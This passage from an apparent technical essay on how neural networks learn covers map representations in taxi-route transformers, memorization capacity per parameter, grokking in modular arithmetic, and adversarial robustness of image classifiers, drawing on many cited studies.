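A narrower network made fewer of these errors, whereas crowded storage should cause more, though other differences between the networks complicate the comparison. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks with 48 layers but only 384 dimensions, about 88 million parameters in all, on the same random walks. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, the one with ordinary training had the wrong intersection strongest at 0.6% of steps, about a third of the large network's rate, and it succeeded on 78% of the adversarial detours.

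The narrower network trained for six passes through the data and the large one for only one, so longer training may explain the narrower network's advantage. Still, the narrower network's features fill about 210 dimensions, not many fewer than the large network's 244. The large network had room to spread its intersections out over more dimensions but didn't, so its interference is hard to attribute to a shortage of capacity, unless other information needs the remaining dimensions.

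Teoh and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary training inherently makes a transformer compress the past into a compact state, because attention can look up any earlier token when needed. Their method also trains the network to predict its own next internal state from the current state and the next token. They prove that if a network does this and predicts the next token perfectly, its state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. On the random walks, the added objective made the streets easier to decode, raising the share of correct next intersections from 82% to 95%. It hardly changed success on detours, which rose from 77.5% to 78.5%. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a compact state, but on this data it came close to producing one.

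Beckmann and colleagues also trained the narrower network themselves and tracked its development. After 1,500 of 300,000 steps, it had the right set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but its activations reliably identified only 9% of intersections. By the end of training, the activations reliably identified nearly all intersections, and success on detours rose over the same period. The network seems to have learned groups of similar intersections before it learned to distinguish the intersections within each group. In this run, training on ordinary prediction error was enough to make the coarse representation precise.

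### Networks trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues used the same methods on the two networks that failed most badly and found much less evidence in their favor, so the more favorable view of the random-walk network does not extend to them.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 13% | 17% | 99.6% |
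| Intersections where the position edit usually works | 15% | 17% | 94% |
| Next intersection decoded | 24% | 12% | 89% |
| Exact set of legal moves | 18% | 22% | 99% |
| Median error in following the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |
| Success with 75% adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63% |

Both networks have a working compass but show little sign of an accurate map, though their low scores don't prove that they lack one. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe found the right intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the method based on averages. But the probe's directions were worse for moving the taxi's encoded position, so much of the information may play no part in choosing a route. The legal-move score is also somewhat unfair to these networks, because a network trained on efficient routes should give a legal but roundabout turn a very low probability.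 Beckmann and colleagues did not trace the causes of these networks' illegal moves, so there is no evidence that interference explains them.

The shortest-path networks support the sufficiency claim better than the random-walk network does. They find excellent routes, apparently using direction and partial information about the streets, but they fail as soon as a detour takes them off the kind of route they were trained on. The noisy shortest-path network still fails this way, although it has about 17 times as many parameters as the other shortest-path network.

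The comparison between training sets also gives the necessity claim some support. On a shortest path, the direction of the goal and the usual turns predict most of what comes next. On a random walk those regularities are much weaker, and a network can't do well without information about which turns are legal at each intersection. Training on the walks produced a map, which is to be expected if a network learns structure once simpler rules stop working. But there were also three times as many random walks as noisy shortest paths. Adding detours to the shortest-path data without changing the number of routes would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

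## Memorization and the limits of capacity

Extra capacity did not help the taxi networks trained on shortest paths to handle detours. Researchers measure how much a network can store by training it on random data, which it can only memorize.

### Random labels

In 2016 the usual explanation for why large networks work on new inputs was that their design, or some restriction during training, kept them from memorizing the training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing the correct labels of photographs with random ones. On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, a network with 1.65 million parameters learned all the random labels. It was right on 9.78% of new photographs, about the rate expected by chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on its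 training data and got about 86% of new photographs right. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Random labels took only a few times longer to learn than true ones.

Nothing in these networks prevents memorization, so something else must explain why they generalize when the labels are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly concludes that the networks generalize well even though the class of functions they can represent is not simple.

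One candidate was *weight decay*, which penalizes large parameters, or *weights*, by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step. It made little difference to accuracy on new photographs (86.03% with it and 85.75% without in one comparison). But AlexNet, an older image classifier, could learn the random labels only without weight decay. Other networks learned them either way, so this is at most a hint that weight decay makes memorizing harder.

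When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, but their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. A single network can therefore learn a general rule and also memorize exceptions to it.

The random CIFAR10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, only a tenth of a bit per parameter, so the experiment doesn't show the limit of capacity. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each, although fitting them smoothly takes many more parameters.

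### Bits per parameter

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the limit by training small transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A network that has learned a string assigns high probabilities to the string's tokens, which a compression program can use to encode the string in fewer bits. The paper defines the amount memorized as the number of bits saved.

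The networks memorized small sets of strings completely. As the experimenters added more strings, the total amount memorized levelled off. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings.

Across network sizes, networks memorized an average of 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter occupied 16 bits of memory, and 3.8 when it occupied 32. Morris and colleagues give 3.6 as their overall figure. At that rate, a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, which occupy two gigabytes, can memorize about 450 megabytes. This is a lower bound, because training might not produce the most compact way to store the strings.

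Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers that had to learn one random label per example. The difference may come partly from the training and partly from the task, since the networks in the random-string experiment predicted every token of each string. The 3.6 bits figure is therefore not universal, and any argument that uses it should still hold if the true figure is five times smaller.

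### The size of a table

We can use these figures to calculate how large a network must be to store every answer to an arithmetic problem. *Addition modulo 113* works like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to store.

| Table | Pairs | Bits per answer | Total bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
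|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | 6.8 | 87,000 | 24,000 |
| Sums of numbers up to 999 | 1 million | 11.0 | 11 million | 3 million |
| Sums of numbers up to 999,999 | 1 trillion | 20.9 | 21 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Sums of fifteen-digit numbers | 10³⁰ | 50.8 | 5 × 10³¹ | 10³¹ |

Storing a + b and b + a only once would halve these numbers, but this hardly matters when each extra digit multiplies the size of the table by more than 100. Long sums are *combinatorial* inputs, meaning that they have several parts that can vary independently. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so a table soon becomes too large for any network to store.

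The table also outgrows the training data, because it can contain only answers that appear in that data. Writing out every six-digit sum once, at about eight tokens each, would take 8 trillion tokens, more than half of the 15 trillion training tokens that Morris and colleagues cite for a recent language model with 8 billion parameters.

Partial rules avoid this growth because each depends on only a few parts of the input. The 100-entry table for last digits works for sums of any length, and the 1,036 disc patterns in Othello cover every possible board. Rules can also be good enough without being exact. A network that stored only the 3-million-parameter table of three-digit sums could look up the sum of the first halves of two six-digit numbers, multiply it by 1,000 and add 999. The result would always be within 999 of the right answer. If the network also looked up the sum of the second halves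 in the same table and carried the 1 where necessary, the answer would be exact. This last step turns a rough rule into a procedure and needs very little extra space.

Networks learn partial rules even when a full table would fit. All the additions of numbers up to 300 would fit into about 230,000 parameters, and Llama3-8B has 8 billion. The 3,200 neurons that are enough for its additions contain about 39 million parameters, though these probably do other work as well. So the heuristics save no space over that range. More likely, the network learns them because each one helps with many sums, including sums that never appeared in the training text.

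Limited capacity doesn't explain the failures on detours either. The smaller taxi network had 89 million parameters. Storing the streets of Manhattan would take roughly 33,000, and storing the best turn for every combination of intersection and destination would take another 6 million.

### More data than a network can store

A limit on the size of a table doesn't affect training by itself. A network with 100 million parameters can't store every six-digit sum, but if its training data contain only a million of them, it can memorize those and make no errors in training. Its table fails only on new sums, which don't count toward the training error. Training starts to push the network away from memorizing when the data exceed its capacity, because memorizing then leaves errors that training can still reduce.

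Morris and colleagues studied this with ordinary text. To separate memorized details from general knowledge of the language, they counted only the bits a network saved beyond those saved by a reference model, such as a larger model trained on much more text. As they increased the amount of text, the amount memorized rose until it approached capacity and then fell. Performance on new text got worse as the data approached capacity and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest as "one theory" that a network with no room left for individual texts has to share information between them.

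A network can share information across examples without a structured model, since a heuristic also stores once what many examples have in common. Current language models are trained on far more data than they could store without such sharing. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes, and Morris and colleagues put its training text at about 7 terabytes. That is roughly 2,000 times as much, and text can't be compressed that far. Yet Llama3-8B does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. Exceeding capacity rules out a complete table of the training data, but it doesn't show whether the model learned many rules or one algorithm.

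### Delayed generalization

In small networks, a general algorithm sometimes replaces memorized answers during training, even though the network has plenty of room to store them. In this process, called *grokking*, a network first learns its training data perfectly while doing badly on new examples, and only much later does well on both. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Morris and colleagues use the same word for their result, but they compared separate networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas grokking usually means a delay within one training run.

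In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 examples, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the other pairs rose from a low level to nearly 100%.

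The trained network adds by rotation, like the language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, but 113 steps around any of its circles lead back to the start. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps.

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into the matching formula for sin(w(a + b)).
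3. The output stage gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other.

With one value of k, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

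Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing the waves for the five values of k from the network's output, which made the network worse than chance in the runs where they reported the result. Removing all the other waves instead cut the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%.

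Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it in snapshots from earlier in training. The network finished memorizing after about 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, its performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on the five waves, but its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed because the memorized answers interfered with the algorithm. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots. The measures explain the jump well, but nobody could have used them to predict it without already knowing the algorithm.

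### A table that would have fitted

Based on the dimensions Nanda and colleagues give, the network has about 227,000 parameters. The answers to the training pairs contain 26,000 bits, which would take up about 7,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. The complete table for all pairs would need about 24,000 parameters at that rate, or about 111,000 at Song and Ye's lower figure for bits per parameter, which is about half of the network. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain why the network lost its memorized answers.

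The more likely reason is weight decay, which applies at every step of training, regardless of how much capacity is unused. Without weight decay or a similar restriction, the same kind of network memorized the training pairs and showed no sign of the algorithm.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, worked out how such a penalty could have this effect. Training minimizes the sum

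(prediction error) + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, larger logits make the network more confident and reduce the prediction error further, so training keeps increasing them. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which the second term penalizes. If two circuits both give the right answers, training strengthens the more *efficient* one, which produces the same logits from smaller weights. This leads to a delay if the efficient circuit is also the slower one to learn.

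Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training data grow, because the weights have to accommodate every new example. An algorithm that generalizes already gives the right answer for new examples, so it doesn't need larger weights. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the algorithm. For a given logit, the memorizing networks had larger weights when trained on more data, but the other networks did not.

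There should therefore be a critical amount of data below which memorizing takes smaller weights than the algorithm does. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the algorithm would lose it if trained further on a small enough part of the data, and it did. Below a certain size, accuracy on new pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on that size. Some networks ended up with a mixture of both circuits, including one that got 83% of new pairs right, but this clearly happened in only about six of 200 runs.

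Nanda and colleagues' other runs mostly fit this account. With a modulus of 53 instead of 113, 30% of the pairs is only about 840 examples, and the network generalized only when they made weight decay five times stronger. With 401, 30% is about 48,000 examples, and the network generalized without a delay. But with 10% of the pairs for 401, about 16,000 examples, it memorized and never generalized. Since 3,830 examples had been enough for 113, the critical amount of data evidently depends on the task.

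Grokking is good evidence for part of the necessity claim. Training replaced a working shortcut with a general procedure, and this lowered the training objective, which the force-based solution for orbits did not do. But the pressure toward the general procedure came from a setting the experimenters chose, and the lost algorithm shows that training discards structure once a shortcut lowers the objective more.

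The shortcut in these experiments was also a table, not a bag of heuristics. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being only two kinds of circuit, a memorizing kind that is learned quickly but is inefficient and a general kind that is learned slowly but is efficient. On realistic tasks, they expect a wide range of circuits between the two. Heuristics belong in that range, since they are more efficient than a table. Whether weight decay would replace a good set of heuristics with an algorithm depends on how quickly the heuristics become less efficient as the data grows, which these experiments did not measure. In Pythia-6.9B, the arithmetic heuristics survived to the end of training.

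### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete because other researchers had seen grokking without weight decay. They suspect that something else in training has a similar effect.

Studies disagree about how much weight decay matters. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that it is the dominant factor and works only within a narrow range. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a threshold for forming the trigonometric structure. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 by learning rate and weight decay. Depending on the combination, the network memorized, grokked, learned the training data and then lost it, or never learned it. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), however, a two-layer network learned modular addition without weight decay.

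That network trained on 80% of the pairs, which may explain the disagreement. With weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized immediately when trained on at least 60% of the pairs and took longer when trained on fewer. A network with plenty of examples may not need much of a penalty to generalize.

The size of the initial weights matters too. In one run on addition modulo 17, *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) started the network with weights five times the usual size so that it would memorize first. The network took about 26 times as long to reach 90% accuracy on new pairs as it did to reach 100% on the training pairs.

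*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one *core feature* equal to the label multiplied by a small number ε, and several hundred features of pure noise. The core feature always gives the right label, but it is so small that the model takes time of order 1/ε to learn to use it. Meanwhile, the model quickly fits most of the training labels from chance patterns in the noise. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, accuracy on new examples rose long after accuracy on the training data did, even with no weight decay.

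Whether the model learns the core feature depends on whether it has enough noise features to memorize the labels. If there are fewer noise features than examples, the model can't fit all the labels exactly using noise, and the remaining error pushes it to learn the core feature. If there are more, it can fit every label using noise, so no error remains and its accuracy on new examples ends at chance.

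Weight decay can even do harm in this model, because it favours solutions with small weights and the general solution isn't always one of them. The core feature is so small that the model needs large weights to use it, and weight decay penalizes these heavily. With ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 kept the model from reaching 95% accuracy on new examples.

### How fast a network memorizes

Song and Ye tested whether grokking begins as soon as a network has room to memorize its training data, using small transformers of many sizes trained on modular division. For the prime 113, the training answers would fill a network of about 55,000 parameters, at their figure of 0.785 bits per parameter. Networks slightly too small to memorize the answers could already learn division, and many with more than enough room also learned it without memorizing first. These results don't fit the idea that networks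 always memorize until they are full.

The outcome seems to depend on which process is faster. Song and Ye measured how long each network took to memorize an equal amount of random data. A network took about 15 epochs when the data filled 2% of its capacity and more than 3,000 when the data filled half. Unlike saturation, limited capacity therefore has a gradual effect, which begins long before a network is full.

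Larger networks learned both division and random labels faster, but the speedup was greater for random labels. Above a certain size, networks memorized first and found the general solution later, a delay known as grokking. Across ten primes, the size at which both tasks took equally long to learn closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although grokking began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

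More data had the opposite effect. Song and Ye predicted from the trends in their measurements that no network of any size would consistently memorize first for primes above about 168. They still found such networks at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

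## Image classifiers and sensitivity to small input changes

In the control loop, a higher gain amplified the sensor's noise along with the error. A neural network can also turn a small change in its input into a large change in its output. Its closest equivalent to gain is its *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. The proportional controller's Lipschitz constant equals its gain, because with a gain of 15, any change in the reading changes the correction by 15 times as much. A network is more sensitive near some inputs than others, and the constant gives only its maximum sensitivity.

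Most research on this sensitivity concerns image classifiers. A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. Researchers usually measure the size of a change to the image by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these numbers.

### Layer gains multiply

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The *norm* of the matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. The ReLU never stretches a change, so the norm is an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant.

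These factors multiply across layers, so ten layers of norm 2, which can each at most double a change, have a combined bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that a network's Lipschitz constant can therefore grow exponentially with its depth. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues calculated bounds for eight layers of AlexNet. The largest was 11, but the product of all eight is about 790,000.

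### A guaranteed radius

A bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee about predictions. Suppose a classifier computes a number f(x) from an image x and answers "cat" if f(x) is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The *margin* is the distance of f(x) from zero. Let K be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f.

1. A change of length r in the image changes f by at most K × r.
2. To reverse the answer, f has to change by at least the margin.
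3. So no change shorter than the margin divided by K can reverse the answer.

With a margin of 2, the prediction is guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.2 if K is 10, but only within about 0.002 if K is 1,024. If there are more than two classes, each difference between the winning class's logit and another class's logit gives a radius, and the guarantee holds only within the smallest one.

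The Lipschitz constant is of little use for judging a classifier's robustness without the margin, which is the gap between its top two scores. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten makes both the constant and the margin ten times larger, so the radius within which the classification is guaranteed not to change stays the same. A heater controller's output can't be rescaled freely in this way, because a kilowatt of heat has a fixed effect on the room.

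The guarantee also depends on a good estimate of K. Calculating a network's exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, which makes it impractical for large networks. The product of the layer norms is easy to calculate but usually far too high, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Suppose that the odd layers of a ten-layer network double the first of two coordinates and halve the second, while the even layers do the reverse. Each layer has norm 2, so the product is 1,024. But each even layer undoes the layer before it, so for positive inputs the network returns its input unchanged, with a constant of 1.

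*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that a network's Lipschitz constant can be 0 even when its layer norms are arbitrarily large, because a ReLU can block a signal completely. Better methods for bounding the constant account for how layers interact. On CIFAR10, the method in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) tightened the bound from 35.45 to 13.58.

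A low upper bound on a classifier's Lipschitz constant guarantees that it is stable under small input changes. But even a high true constant doesn't prove that the classifier is fragile, because its output may change fastest around inputs that don't resemble real images.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper also first brought wide attention to adversarial examples in deep networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network choose a particular wrong class. In every network they studied, and for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. AlexNet had correctly classified the original images printed in the paper, but it classified all the changed versions as ostriches.

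More detailed tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of about 1 per pixel made the digits barely readable, but about half of the answers were still correct.

A rough calculation explains most of this difference. Near any given image, the output responds most strongly to change in one direction. Random noise spreads over all 784 directions, so only about 1/√784, or 1/28, of its length falls along that one, while an adversary can put the whole change there. Noise would have to be about 28 times as large to have the same effect, or 1.7 per pixel instead of 0.06. Networks are not linear, so the calculation gives only the order of magnitude, but it shows why a classifier can tolerate a lot of noise despite a high Lipschitz constant. The control loop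 could not tolerate noise in this way, because the noise came through a single sensor and the gain applied to all of it.

The changes also worked on networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST images. Changes designed for one network, enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, gave the other an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets that are too rare to turn up in a test set but close to almost every image. That would explain why ordinary tests miss them, but not why separately trained networks have the same weaknesses.

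### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the weaknesses come from the images themselves. It defines a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every image. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using useful features even when they aren't robust.

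To test this, they changed each CIFAR10 training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships marked as frogs. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. In a harder version, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in them predicted the wrong class. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time. It can only have learned this from the tiny changes, so they must contain patterns that predict the class in real photographs.

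Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, rebuilding the training images so that they mainly contained the features used by a robust classifier. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was fairly resistant to attack. Fragility therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method. Learning from similar patterns may also explain why separately trained networks share weaknesses.

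Predictive but fragile features closely resemble the heuristics in the arithmetic networks. Each feature gives useful evidence on typical inputs, and the classifier adds up the evidence. These features support the sufficiency claim as long as the tolerance applies to ordinary photographs. The experiments show that they are enough for a good deal of accuracy on their own, but not how much of the usual 95.3% accuracy depends on them.

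Later papers dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many respond to small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both kinds exist.

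### The cost in accuracy

The main defence is *adversarial training*. Each step searches for the allowed change to a training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. This makes the network rely less on fragile features, but those features are useful, so giving them up may lower accuracy on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this happens in a simple setting in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

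*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) works through an example of this type. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the rest. There are also d weak features, each a random number with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000, the mean of each weak feature is 0.1y, and its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is practically never wrong. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.2 can move that average from 0.1y to −0.1y, so that its sign is practically always wrong. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, whose values are 1 and −1. A classifier that relies on the weak features therefore scores about 100% on ordinary inputs and 0% under attack, while one that relies on the strong feature scores 90% on both.

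The example also shows how a bag of heuristics can be very accurate yet fail badly under attack. Ten thousand rules, each barely better than a coin toss, together give near-perfect answers because their errors are independent and cancel out, but an adversary can make all the rules wrong at once.

The trade-off arises only because the strong feature is wrong in 10% of cases. If it were always right, a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds a fragile one and adversarial training finds the robust one. In such cases, robustness does not reduce accuracy, and the difficulty is in the training.

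*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts that hold only in the training environment. It argues for using features that cause the label, because these stay predictive when the environment changes. The view that some of the lost accuracy was not worth keeping is reasonable for a classifier that will be used in new conditions, but a user whose photographs resemble the training set still gets more wrong answers. The trade-off may also depend on the amount of data, since according to a review of earlier work in *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), allowing for attacks can raise accuracy when the training set is small but tends to lower it when the set is large.

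In practice, adversarial training substantially reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Where published results existed for the same architecture, the robust networks' accuracy on ordinary images was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR10 (for networks meant to resist attacks that change every pixel value slightly) and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a percentage point. The comparison is approximate because the ordinary networks came from other sources and may have had different training data.

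### Certified and empirical robustness

Researchers measure robustness in two ways, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two results. *Empirical* robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right under a standard set of attacks. It may be too high, because a stronger attack could succeed where these fail. *Certified* robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the allowed change. This measure may understate robustness, because a classifier can be stable on an image even when no one has proved it.

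*Randomized smoothing* certifies a classifier by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of an image, and its guarantee holds with high probability. A bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee that holds with certainty, but it works well only if the network's design makes the product bound tight. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching any change. Every layer, and therefore the whole network, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The certified scores in the table are for these networks and exclude randomized smoothing. For empirical robustness on ImageNet, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list scores for four strong classifiers, and the table includes the best of them.

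| Images | Measure | Allowed change | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Empirical | 8/255 in every pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | Empirical | 4/255 in every pixel value | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
| CIFAR10 | Certified | Length of 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR10 | Certified | Length of 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
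| ImageNet | Certified | Length of 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Certified | Length of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The certified scores on CIFAR10 look better than they are because they cover much smaller changes. Changing each of a CIFAR10 image's 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, which is 12 times the smaller certified radius and four times the larger one. Attacks still succeed on nearly a fifth of the CIFAR10 photographs that the best classifier otherwise gets right.

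The empirical scores apply to only one kind of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tried nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. When each model was scored by its worst result, robustness was below random guessing. Adversarial training seems to protect only against the kinds of input changes used in training, much as an oscillator in a controller helps only at its own frequency.

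### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a theorem, under four main assumptions, which suggests that larger networks can be less sensitive to small input changes. If capacity were the counterpart of gain, larger networks should be more sensitive.

- The training set has n independent examples of d numbers each, and the labels contain some noise that nobody could predict from the inputs.
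- The network fits the training labels more closely than the noise level allows without memorizing, so it has memorized part of the noise.
- The network has p parameters of limited size, and a small change in them changes its output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any function with a low Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and a mixture of several such distributions is also acceptable.

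Under these assumptions, the network's Lipschitz constant is very likely to be at least of order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and how closely the network fits it.

In outline, the proof considers a single function with Lipschitz constant L and labels that are coin tosses, +1 or −1. To fit the labels, the function must be close to +1 on about half of the inputs and close to −1 on the others. Isoperimetry makes at least one of these values rare, with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). The probability of fitting all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This bound is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

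MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 100,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 22 to fit noisy labels on a dataset of this size and dimension. The bound falls to about 7 with a million parameters and to 1 with 47 million. At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 55,000 parameters could store all 60,000 labels, so most of the extra parameters are needed to fit the labels smoothly.

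These numbers are probably too high for real digits, because neighbouring pixels are related, so the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. With an effective dimension of 15, the bound at 100,000 parameters is only 3. Bubeck and Sellke consider a range of 15 to 150, which would put the size needed for a smooth fit at one to ten million parameters. They compare this with Madry and colleagues' MNIST experiment, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet they suggest 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with two billion in Hu and colleagues' largest network. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole discussion "highly speculative".

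The bound on sensitivity also depends on what is assumed about the inputs. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a lower bound for any data in a limited region, but it is only of order √(n/p), where n is the number of training examples and p is the number of parameters. For MNIST and 100,000 parameters, √(n/p) is less than 1, so the bound hardly restricts the network.

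### More capacity, less sensitivity

The law distinguishes a network's capacity from its gain, which the comparison with control treats as one. The network's counterpart of gain is its Lipschitz constant, and more capacity lowers the smallest value this constant can have. A larger network can therefore, in principle, fit the same data with less sensitivity, whereas raising the gain in the control loop to reduce the error meant accepting more noise.

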